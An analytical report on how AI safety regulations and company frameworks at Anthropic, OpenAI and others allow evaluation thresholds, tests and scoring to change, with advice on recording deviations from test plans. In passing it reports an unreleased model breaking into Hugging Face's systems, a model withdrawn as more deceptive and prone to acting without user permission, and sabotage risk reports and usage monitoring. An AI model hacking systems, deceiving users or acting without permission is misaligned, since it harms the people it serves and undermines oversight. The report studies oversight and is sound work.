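The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either to check a company's compliance when the office lacks enough information or to investigate risks across the EU. The office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. A request for access to the model must state its purpose and reasons, and the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand. This prior consultation covers whether to evaluate a model, not how to score it or when to change the method.

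The European Commission published draft rules for these evaluations in March 2026. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes the draft's provisions on technical access, outside experts and enforcement. The final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, took effect on 10 August 2026. It allows the Commission to demand as much access as the company's own employees have, and to make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

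The regulation contains no rule on fixing the evaluation method in advance or changing it later, though it sets detailed rules for how a company facing a fine may respond. The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages and in type no smaller than 12 point. It may see the documents mentioned in those findings, but it has no general right to the Commission's internal documents, which may be the only record of a change in scoring.

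The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, made seven recommendations on the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). They included stronger rules on experts' independence, longer evaluations, access to models without their safeguards, and published summaries of the findings. The final regulation requires experts to declare their interests, which Uuk had said was missing from the draft, but it does not require the Commission to publish summaries.

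None of Uuk's seven recommendations was about setting or changing methods, but one could affect them. It would let the Commission extend an evaluation at any stage to make it thorough. Extra time could help evaluators correct poor elicitation, but they would need a rule for extensions or a statistical method that allows for them.

The Commission has good reason to keep its test tasks secret, but it could leave a sealed plan with members of its scientific panel before it gets access to the model. Panel members can also serve as evaluators, so the Commission would have to choose members who were not working on that test.

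### California and New York: publish within 30 days

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Its rules on frameworks cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. These developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification for the change.

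The framework must describe the developer's approach to updates, "including any criteria that trigger updates", but the law does not require the developer to adopt such criteria. It also does not define a material modification. Raising a threshold from 50% to 70% is surely material. It is less clear whether correcting a statistical error is material, even if the correction changes results as much as METR's did. If the framework does not mention the statistical method, the correction may not modify the framework at all.

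Under the law's wording, the 30-day period begins only when the developer modifies its framework. National Law Review summarises the duty as updating the framework within 30 days of any material change, which could suggest that an outside event, such as a new hacking technique, also begins the period.

The law also does not settle which framework binds a developer between the day it makes a change and the day it publishes it. Suppose a developer raises a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 2 March that would have crossed the old one, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. It has met the 30-day deadline. It also had to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the release date, so an attentive reader might have noticed a mismatch with the framework then published. California's Attorney General, who alone can seek the penalty, could argue that the old framework still bound the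 company on 2 March because it was the only one the public could see.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same 30-day rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs slightly from California's law. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" thresholds and assessments, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A framework that describes testing in more detail would bring more changes of method under the 30-day rule.

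The original New York law was stricter. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it required developers to detail their testing procedures and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments dropped the audit and the ban. They also gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, which could require developers to send it their frameworks directly.

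In both states, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. If the framework required an outside reviewer to approve any easier scoring rule, the state could enforce that requirement. But the developer could also delete the requirement and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. A cautious legal department might advise against including the requirement at all.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

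The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a voluntary agreement, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive reports from the internal team and the auditor or evaluator.

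The six companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The Accord specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. They could use those meetings to adopt a common rule for changing tests. Until they do, an auditor may criticise a changed test, but the company does not have to consult the auditor before changing it.

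Defense One (2026) reports that a June 2026 US executive order directed agencies to create a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". If officials later change the benchmark, a model could move in or out of that category without the public knowing why.

### What happens if a company changes its scorer?

These rules require little before a test changes, as an invented case shows. A week before release, a developer finds that its model has solved 16 of the 100 tasks in the earlier example, too many for it to pass. The developer replaces its human markers with an AI judge, which counts only 12 successes, and the model passes.

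Nobody outside the company has to agree to the change or be told of it before release day. Under the EU Code, the AI Office would normally receive a description of the judge by the release date, probably along with the human markers' score. In California, the developer would publish a summary of its assessment when it released the model. It would have to justify the change of scorer only if the framework covered scoring and the change was material, and it could do so up to 30 days later. The auditor under the White House Accord might object, but perhaps not until the model was on sale.

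### Notice or approval?

A company that has to wait for approval to improve a weak test may keep using the weak one in the meantime. A duty to give notice avoids this delay and still leaves a record that outsiders can criticise.

It is also hard to write an approval rule when nobody agrees on what a good test looks like. When Hochul signed the original New York law, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis described an earlier version of SB 53 as a "light-touch" measure that set no particular standards for safety plans. Legislators can pass a law without such standards before the science is settled, and it will not lock developers into today's methods.

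One argument for requiring approval is that notice after release may come too late. Once a company has made a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) available to download, it cannot recall every copy. The penalties are also small. For any company covered by California's framework rules, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, which may be worth paying to avoid delaying a major release. A third argument is that the company itself makes the first judgement about whether a change is material.

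A second bill with the same general title, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) of 15 May, would go further by requiring the state to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. Developers would still not need permission for each change, but they could not weaken a framework below the minimum.

A law could require approval only for changes that might make a test easier to pass. Where no regulator is ready to approve changes, lawmakers could at least move the publication deadline, so that a company had to publish a looser threshold or scoring rule 30 days before relying on it. Stricter ones could take effect immediately. Some companies would then have to wait 30 days to correct an error that had made a model look more dangerous than it was, so the law could let an independent reviewer shorten the wait.

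## What happened when AI companies changed their own thresholds and tests?

The law mostly lets AI companies change their safety frameworks first and explain afterwards, so the main limits on such changes are the companies' own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their frameworks since 2023, sometimes just as a model was approaching one of their thresholds.

In a safety framework, a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons. It would also reach ASL-3 if it solved half of a set of tasks chosen to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and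 survive without human help. Anthropic promised to stop training such a model until the company's security was strong enough, and not to release it until expert attackers had failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

### Who may amend a framework?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company to account. The Trust can therefore advise on a change but not refuse it. Anthropic used to promise to publish the new text before a change took effect. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also allows publication on the day the change takes effect. Each version includes a changelog.

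Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates. The group may ask independent experts for their opinions but does not have to. The company's leaders make the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release.

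Both companies also keep separate documents for their legal duties, so a change to the better-known voluntary policy may not trigger the statutory duty to give notice. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that leaders such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose updates to OpenAI's legal document, and that the company reviews it at least once a year.

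Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and assigned internal councils to review how staff apply it. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A new threshold can only add safeguards, so this change gives less reason for suspicion than most changes at the other two companies.

Anthropic's procedure does not restrict when a change can be made, so the board can approve one after staff have seen a model's results, and the change can apply to that model. The table below compares the main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI on four questions. "Yes" in the last column means that the change could have affected a decision, whether or not it did.

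| Change | Kind | Results already known? | Who was consulted? | Could it alter a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: broad arguments replace fixed tests | Tests and thresholds | Yes, but no model was close | The Trust, as the policy requires | Yes, for later models |
| Anthropic, March 2025: no promise to prepare the next level's tests | Timing of tests | Unclear | The Trust | Yes, it could have delayed Claude Opus 4 |
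| Anthropic, May 2025: narrower security standard | What follows | Almost certainly | The Trust | Yes |
| Anthropic, early 2026: a staff survey replaces saturated tests | Tests and scoring | Yes | Anthropic staff | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026: version 3.0 | Thresholds and what follows | Yes | The Trust | Yes, for later models |
| OpenAI, April 2025: new framework | Thresholds and what follows | Yes, and none showed a severe risk | Outside experts | Yes |
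| OpenAI, August 2026: planned rewrite | Not yet settled | Yes | Outside organisations, later | Yes |

### Defining the next level first

In 2023, Anthropic could not specify safeguards for models several generations away, and compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised instead that once a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, it would not train that model further until it had defined ASL-4 and developed tests for ASL-4 warning signs. This meant it would define the next level of danger before it had a finished ASL-3 model waiting for release.

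The policy also included a rule for changing tests that proved too strict. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early, when a model would still need about six times as much "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) to become dangerous. If a model triggered a test, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that this safety buffer was larger than sixfold and the model was not close to the next level, it would write a new test, which the board had to approve before training resumed.

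This rule set out when it applied, what could be changed, who would decide and what the safe default was. But it would apply only after a model had triggered a test, and the people investigating would have an obvious interest in finding the test too strict. A second rule covered the opposite mistake. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

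### The October 2024 rewrite

Anthropic dropped fixed tests in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to the policy's changelog, predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and the best tests changed so often that getting board approval in advance was impractical. Anthropic would instead have to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

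That default rightly puts the burden of proof on the case for safety, as a statistical test does when danger is its null hypothesis. But "far enough" has no cut-off, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough. In the rewrite, Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer, on which the 2023 rule for replacing strict tests had depended, because evaluation science was not yet advanced enough to predict it with confidence.

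Anthropic changed self-replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint". Previously, a model that solved half the tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under the new policy, similar performance would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic now believed abilities at this level did not justify ASL-3.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also lists four ways it fell short of the old policy. It finished a round of tests three days late, replaced its autonomy tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic elicitation techniques, and ran tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk minimal in every case. The new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the buffer requirement.

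Both changes may have been sensible. Because of the three-month schedule, teams spent time on frequent testing that they could have spent improving the tests. But when a company relaxes a requirement it has just missed, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it would have done so anyway.

Outsiders also struggled to tell whether a threshold had moved. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accused the company of treating the old autonomy threshold as a mere early-warning line. An Anthropic employee disputed this. Another commenter examined the documents and read the threshold as a 50% success rate on a broad class of tasks, of which the five in Anthropic's test were only a sample. The critic withdrew the accusation and apologised.

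Even if that reading is right, five tasks make a weak test. A model that could solve exactly half of all such tasks would have a 50% chance of solving two or fewer of the five.

The same critic objected that the new rules for releasing a model were little more than a decision by two executives, and wanted strong outside auditing. One participant in the discussion, who had called the new security standard too vague, later accepted an argument for flexibility, which was that nobody yet knew which security measures would matter most, so promising to adopt particular ones could waste effort.

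### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to prepare the next level's tests in advance. It disclosed this in the changelog for version 2.1, arguing that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, so the promise added needless complexity. Anthropic would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It still defined the next dangers in broad terms. In the same version, it added a higher threshold for weapons, covering substantial help to a state's weapons programme, and split the threshold for AI research into two.

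The next revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It changed the security required once a model reached the threshold. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people stealing a model's weights. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Sophisticated insiders include any employee who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who has the right to request temporary access.

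Anthropic's reason for narrowing the standard did not depend on Opus 4's results. It was concerned about large numbers of people getting help with weapons, and argued that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the model's safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. That may be correct, but Anthropic narrowed the standard days before it had to meet it, although it had had seven months to do so since the October rewrite.

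On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of breaking its 2023 promise, because it was treating the model as ASL-3 without having published the ASL-4 tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define ASL-4 capability thresholds. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests, which the current policy did not include.

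The charge that Anthropic dropped the promise quietly is only partly fair. As Obsolete acknowledged in an update, Anthropic's main version history did not highlight the change, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic also denied that it could change its commitments at any time, saying that changes required board approval and consultation with the Trust. Anthropic had followed a defined procedure, but that procedure allowed it to drop the promise shortly before the promise would have applied.

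### When the tests stopped working

Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. These results meant that Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Because the tests no longer gave strong evidence of low risk, Anthropic kept the stronger safeguards in place, as its default required.

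For AI research, by contrast, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which covered any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The model saturated most of the automated tests for this ability, so its system card, the safety report published with it, relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought that better tools could make the model a replacement for such a researcher within three months.

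The people answering may have known the work better than any benchmark could measure it, but they worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model. The company acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's policy had not specified this replacement in advance. Version 2.2, then in force, required Anthropic to run empirical tests that gave strong evidence, and to start testing for the full threshold once a model passed an easier checkpoint. It did not provide for a survey or set the number of yes answers that would mean the model had crossed the threshold. If three of the 16 had said yes, Anthropic could have reached either conclusion without breaking a rule.

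However, Anthropic had committed to part of its response one model earlier, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. It promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports assess the danger that a model might deliberately undermine its developer's work. Anthropic published one for Opus 4.6, even though it judged that the model was below the threshold. This kind of change rule is useful when a test is becoming less informative. The evaluator may still have to rely on judgement, but some of the consequences no longer depend on what it concludes.

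### Version 3.0 and its successors

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after announcing its conclusion about Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a single, higher threshold replaced the two for AI research. To cross it, a model would have to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the old policy, crossing AI R&D-4 would have obliged Anthropic to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped that obligation, although its new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, may cover some of the same ground.

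The change did not affect the decision on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already made. But it removed a threshold that the next model might well have crossed, when the company was already finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed it.

Version 3.0 also removed language that had implied a promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptably low. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states became an industry recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and added a public "roadmap" of safety goals. It will grade itself against these goals but does not treat them as firm commitments.

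Anthropic said that a company could not achieve some of the higher safeguards without government help, and that governments had moved slowly. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world could become less safe. It thought it more honest to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

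Anthropic published four more versions by July. Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both changed the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic redefined three times in less than five months.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the threshold of doubling the rate of progress referred to progress in AI itself, not researchers' productivity. On its updates page, Anthropic said that neither of the version's two main edits significantly changed the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it gave a broadly similar account but added that the edit to this threshold included "some substantive changes".

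Under version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold just because AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened without it, if overall progress is no faster than before. Suppose the effective compute of the best models has been growing ninefold a year, and would have slowed to threefold without help from AI. Threefold growth takes two years to reach ninefold, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, but growth has only kept its earlier pace. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a constant pace might continue.

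That interpretation is reasonable, but it is also the more lenient one. The question had come up in discussions about what the threshold meant. People often notice an ambiguity only when they try to apply a rule to a real case, and by then they may have a preferred answer. Anthropic at least published its answer and its reasons.

### OpenAI's framework and the Astra model

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version has two thresholds for each risk it tracks. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger, such as attacks with known biological weapons, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could create an unprecedented danger and needs adequate safeguards during development too.

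OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus with stronger requirements. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, arguing that many of the problems needed solutions across society. A high score on a persuasion test would therefore no longer count towards a threshold, although OpenAI kept other rules against using its products for political manipulation.

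Another clause allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and find that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", and that safety experts disagreed about the revision.

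OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper research, so the thresholds alone do not decide the outcome.

OpenAI promised to halt development of Critical models until it had specified suitable safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but had not yet done so when it found that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates this finding to 7 August. In July, a different unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

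OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra projects also remained paused until they met new security requirements, while others continued under those requirements. Whether this kept the promise to halt depends on whether a model that "may" be Critical counts as Critical, and whether the new requirements amounted to the safeguards that OpenAI had promised to specify. The 2025 framework leaves both questions open.

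The measures announced in August made OpenAI's practice stricter. The company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The planned rewrite is harder to judge, because it could also soften the rule on halting development, and OpenAI now knows which model the rule would affect.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described staged reviews. A model needs one safety review to move from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board committee may oversee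 them.

Like Anthropic's positive case, this approach lets a company adopt better tests without amending its rules each time, but it gives outsiders no fixed score to check the result against. A company relying on judgement can still hold a model back. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The report does not specify how good the results would have had to be for release.

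### Should companies be able to revise their commitments?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, has long argued that companies should adopt rough if-then commitments early and revise them as they learn. If they wait for a mature science of evaluation, he argues, dangerous models may arrive before any rules exist. Anthropic's experience with its 2023 policy supports part of this argument. The company could not have known in 2023 which tests would saturate, and its effort to meet ASL-3 led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons.

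Rigid commitments can also distort the tests that trigger them. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic was concerned its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company in that position might look for flaws in every alarming result. It might find it easier to admit that the risk was high if it then only had to publish a report.

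The opposing view is that a promise is not a commitment if the company can revise it just when it starts to bind. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is hard. If the company can withdraw it at that point with its own board's approval, the promise was binding only while it was easy to keep. Obsolete accepted that frameworks should change with new information, but wanted a clear distinction between clarifying a detail and abandoning a promise.

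Anthropic's record gives both its critics and its supporters some evidence. Its policy constrained it in May 2025, when it applied costly safeguards to Opus 4 without being certain that the model needed them. But several of the requirements it removed had become hard to meet or verify, including the sixfold buffer, the AI R&D-4 threshold and the implied promise to pause. Critics can say that Anthropic removed these rules because they were inconvenient, and supporters can say that they were unworkable, since a rule is often both.

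Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI in a personal capacity, at first took a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic's promises had been conditional for some time. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent protection. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause while relying on that footnote, it would have had a reason to understate the risk it was adding. They therefore preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

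They still thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Among other things, they suggested that it commit to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals and require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

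Companies could address much of the dispute by applying a looser threshold, test or safeguard only to models they had not yet begun to test, while applying stricter ones immediately. Under this rule, Opus 4 would have had to meet the older security standard, since testing had almost certainly begun by 14 May. Anthropic could still have adopted version 3.0, but any model already in testing would have remained subject to AI R&D-4. If a company found an old rule unworkable for a model already in testing, it could ask an independent reviewer for an exception and publish the reviewer's decision.

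## How should a result be reported after the protocol has changed?

Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for most of the changes to their frameworks. But to judge whether a change affected a conclusion, readers also need to know what the conclusion would have been under the old rules. Evaluators who depart from a test plan should likewise report their conclusions under both the original plan and the changed one.

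### What a deviation record should contain

Psychologists have worked on this problem for longer than AI evaluators. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) offers a standard table with one row for each deviation. Each row gives the original wording, what the researchers did instead, the type of change, the reason, the timing and the likely effect on how readers should interpret the findings. Timing has five options, from before data collection to after the researchers knew the result of the planned analysis. A separate part of the table lists "unregistered steps", which the plan omitted or described too vaguely to follow.

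In one example from their own work, the plan did not specify whether to treat a county's ruralness as a continuous scale or as three groups. The first author ran the analysis with the scale before realising that the team had meant to use groups. Because they had already seen results, they reported both versions, which gave the same pattern of significant findings.

The record for an AI safety evaluation also needs to include who knew which results and the conclusion under each version of the protocol. Who knew the results matters because a scorer may have seen a model's total when the reviewer who approved the change had not. The following record is for the earlier invented case, in which a developer replaced its human markers a week before release.

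| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned | Human markers score all 100 tasks. The model passes if it solves 13 or fewer. |
| Done | An AI judge scored the same outputs. |
| When | 3 March, one day after the human scores arrived |
| Why | The markers disagreed about nine answers. |
| Who knew what | The head of testing proposed the change and had seen the human total. The reviewer had not. |
| Planned version | 16 solved, so the model does not pass |
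| New version | 12 solved, so the model passes |

Evaluators should fill in the record as they go, because they will forget small changes by the end. *Multi-Stage Registration* recommends a logbook of when and why each deviation happened. It acknowledges that researchers could still lie in the logbook, and aims only to make hiding a deviation a departure from normal practice. The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* provides a form that researchers can complete and submit to an archive. AI evaluators could file their completed form with the final report, which Carro and colleagues already ask them to file with the original plan.

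### One hypothesis, three results

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether six AI models leave out medical information that people need. In one of its 60 invented cases, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired has ten days' supply left of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. A scorer rates the "omission harm" of each answer from 0, when the person has a workable way forward, to 4, when the model does not engage at all.

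The first hypothesis was that each model's typical omission harm would be above 0.5. In his registered plan, Gringras said he would average each model's scores within each case and leave out blank answers. In the main published analysis, he treated every answer as a separate data point and gave blank answers a 4. Only GPT-5.2 produced blanks, which made up 18 of its 125 scores. Scoring them as 4 raised its average from 0.64 to 1.13.

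He also departed from the plan by using pilot data, which supplied 540 of the 785 scores. The last row of this table is a recalculation from his published scores that also excludes the pilot data.

| Version of the analysis | p-value for GPT-5.2 | Models with significant omission harm |
|---|---|---|
| Published: separate answers, blanks score 4 | 0.00003 | 6 of 6 |
| Registered scoring: one average per case, no blanks | 0.08 | 5 of 6 |
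| Registered scoring, without pilot data | About 0.04 | 6 of 6 |

Five models show significant omission harm in every version, while the result for GPT-5.2 depends on the version. Gringras discloses the registered result, but he marks the hypothesis as "supported" in his summary table and puts the exception in a footnote. A better summary would be "supported for five models and unresolved for GPT-5.2".

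The p-value in the first row is so small partly because the published analysis counts repeated answers as independent evidence. In the pilot, each model answered each of 18 cases five times. The third row relies on only 32 answers from GPT-5.2, one per case. None of the three rows reports exactly the test that Gringras registered. He had planned to score all 3,600 answers from the main run this way, but scored only 245.

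Scoring the blanks as 4 also changes what the claim means. In the main run, 85 of GPT-5.2's 86 blank answers used all 2,048 tokens allowed, so the model may have run out of tokens before writing anything visible. A score that includes the blanks describes what a user would receive under these settings, while a score that excludes them describes only the answers the model did give.

Counting or excluding blank replies also reverses another finding. Gringras compared answers to patients with answers to doctors asking about the same cases, and five of the six models left out more for patients. With blanks included, the sixth, GPT-5.2, left out more for doctors, by 0.52 points, because 17 of its 18 blanks were replies to doctors. With blanks excluded, it too left out more for patients, by 0.41 points.

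The result of 0.08 does not clear GPT-5.2 either, because this test presumes that a model does little harm until the data show otherwise.

### Checks that did not happen

Gringras includes a table that compares the registered and actual analysis for all eight hypotheses, but it doesn't show when he made each change or which results he knew at the time. The most serious deviation in the table may be a check that he never ran. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced the main scores, and he planned to compare them with doctors' scores. If their agreement was below 0.60 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, he would revise the AI scorer's instructions.

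Instead, two doctors checked a different AI judge. Only seven of the 100 answers they scored also had a score from Claude. On those seven, Claude's average was 1.43, while the doctors' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. This gap does not prove that Claude was wrong, because seven answers are very few and the doctors used the other judge's more lenient marking scheme, which gives at most 1 to any answer with a workable suggestion. But the omitted check could have shown whether the main scores were sound, and reporting the omission does not replace it.

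Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, report a longer list of deviations. They used an AI model to extract information from 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, and found that the typical paper tests models well behind the best available. Their deviations include the following:

- They replaced the AI model named in the plan with another, mainly because it was cheaper and could cover more papers.
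- Two human coders had to agree on each paper's main model with a kappa of at least 0.80 before the work could continue. The check gave 0.896 when they ran it, but they later reported the agreement as 0.681, which should have stopped them.
- A second rule required a halt if three AI extractors agreed on fewer than 80% of papers. They agreed on 79.2%, and the work went on.
- The coders could not agree well enough on twelve categories of task, so the team merged them into ten.
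- An AI model settled disagreements between the coders, under the direction of one of them. The plan had called for an independent third reviewer.

Some of these changes have measurable effects. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. One coder's labels alone would give 50.2% and the other's 58.6%, so the choice of referee matters only moderately. The missed stops are harder to assess. The team later brought its coding into line with the registered rule, but did not repeat the two-person validation that the plan required. A stop rule is meant to keep researchers from building on a faulty measurement, and by the time they disclose that they missed a stop, they have already built on it.

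### When a deviation strengthens a test

Following the plan is not always better. Lakens (2024) argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* that a deviation can make a test more or less severe. A severe test is likely to prove a claim wrong if it is wrong, and right if it is right (*Preregistration and Transparency*, a chapter of his online textbook).

How severely a test probes the claim that a model is below a threshold depends largely on how often a dangerous model would pass. In the 100-task example, repairing the poor setup and running new tasks would cut that rate from 88% to 4.7%, making the test far more severe. Choosing the most favourable of five scoring rules after seeing the results could make the test less severe by raising the rate from 4.7% to 21%.

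Lakens discusses five situations in which researchers may need to deviate. Each has a likely counterpart in AI evaluation:

| Situation | Example in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The developer withdraws the model halfway through the test. |
| Error in the plan | The registered formula contains a mistake. |
| Missing information | The plan does not say how to score a crashed attempt. |
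| Untested assumption fails | Tasks that the analysis treats as independent are near-copies. |
| Supporting hypothesis proves false | The AI judge cannot recognise a correct solution. |

A deviation can fit one of these categories and still be a bad one. For example, an evaluator who finds that the plan has no rule for crashes can still pick the rule that lets the model pass. Lakens therefore wants researchers to explain how each deviation affected the test's severity and the validity of the conclusion.

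A choice made after seeing the data does not always weaken a test. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, gives the example of police who have no suspect and search a whole DNA database for a match. A match is still strong evidence because a false match is very unlikely. If the chance of a false match is one in a billion and the database holds a million people, the chance of any false match is about one in 1,000. Similarly, if an evaluator searches the logs after a low score and finds that a tool returned an error on every call, the search does not weaken the evidence that the tool was broken.

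Rubin (2025) objects that if a plan permits deviations based on the data, its error rate is unknown, even if each deviation improves the analysis. This criticism is fair when an evaluator makes such a change and still quotes the original 4.7%. The evaluator can avoid it by running the corrected test on new tasks or using one of the statistical methods described earlier.

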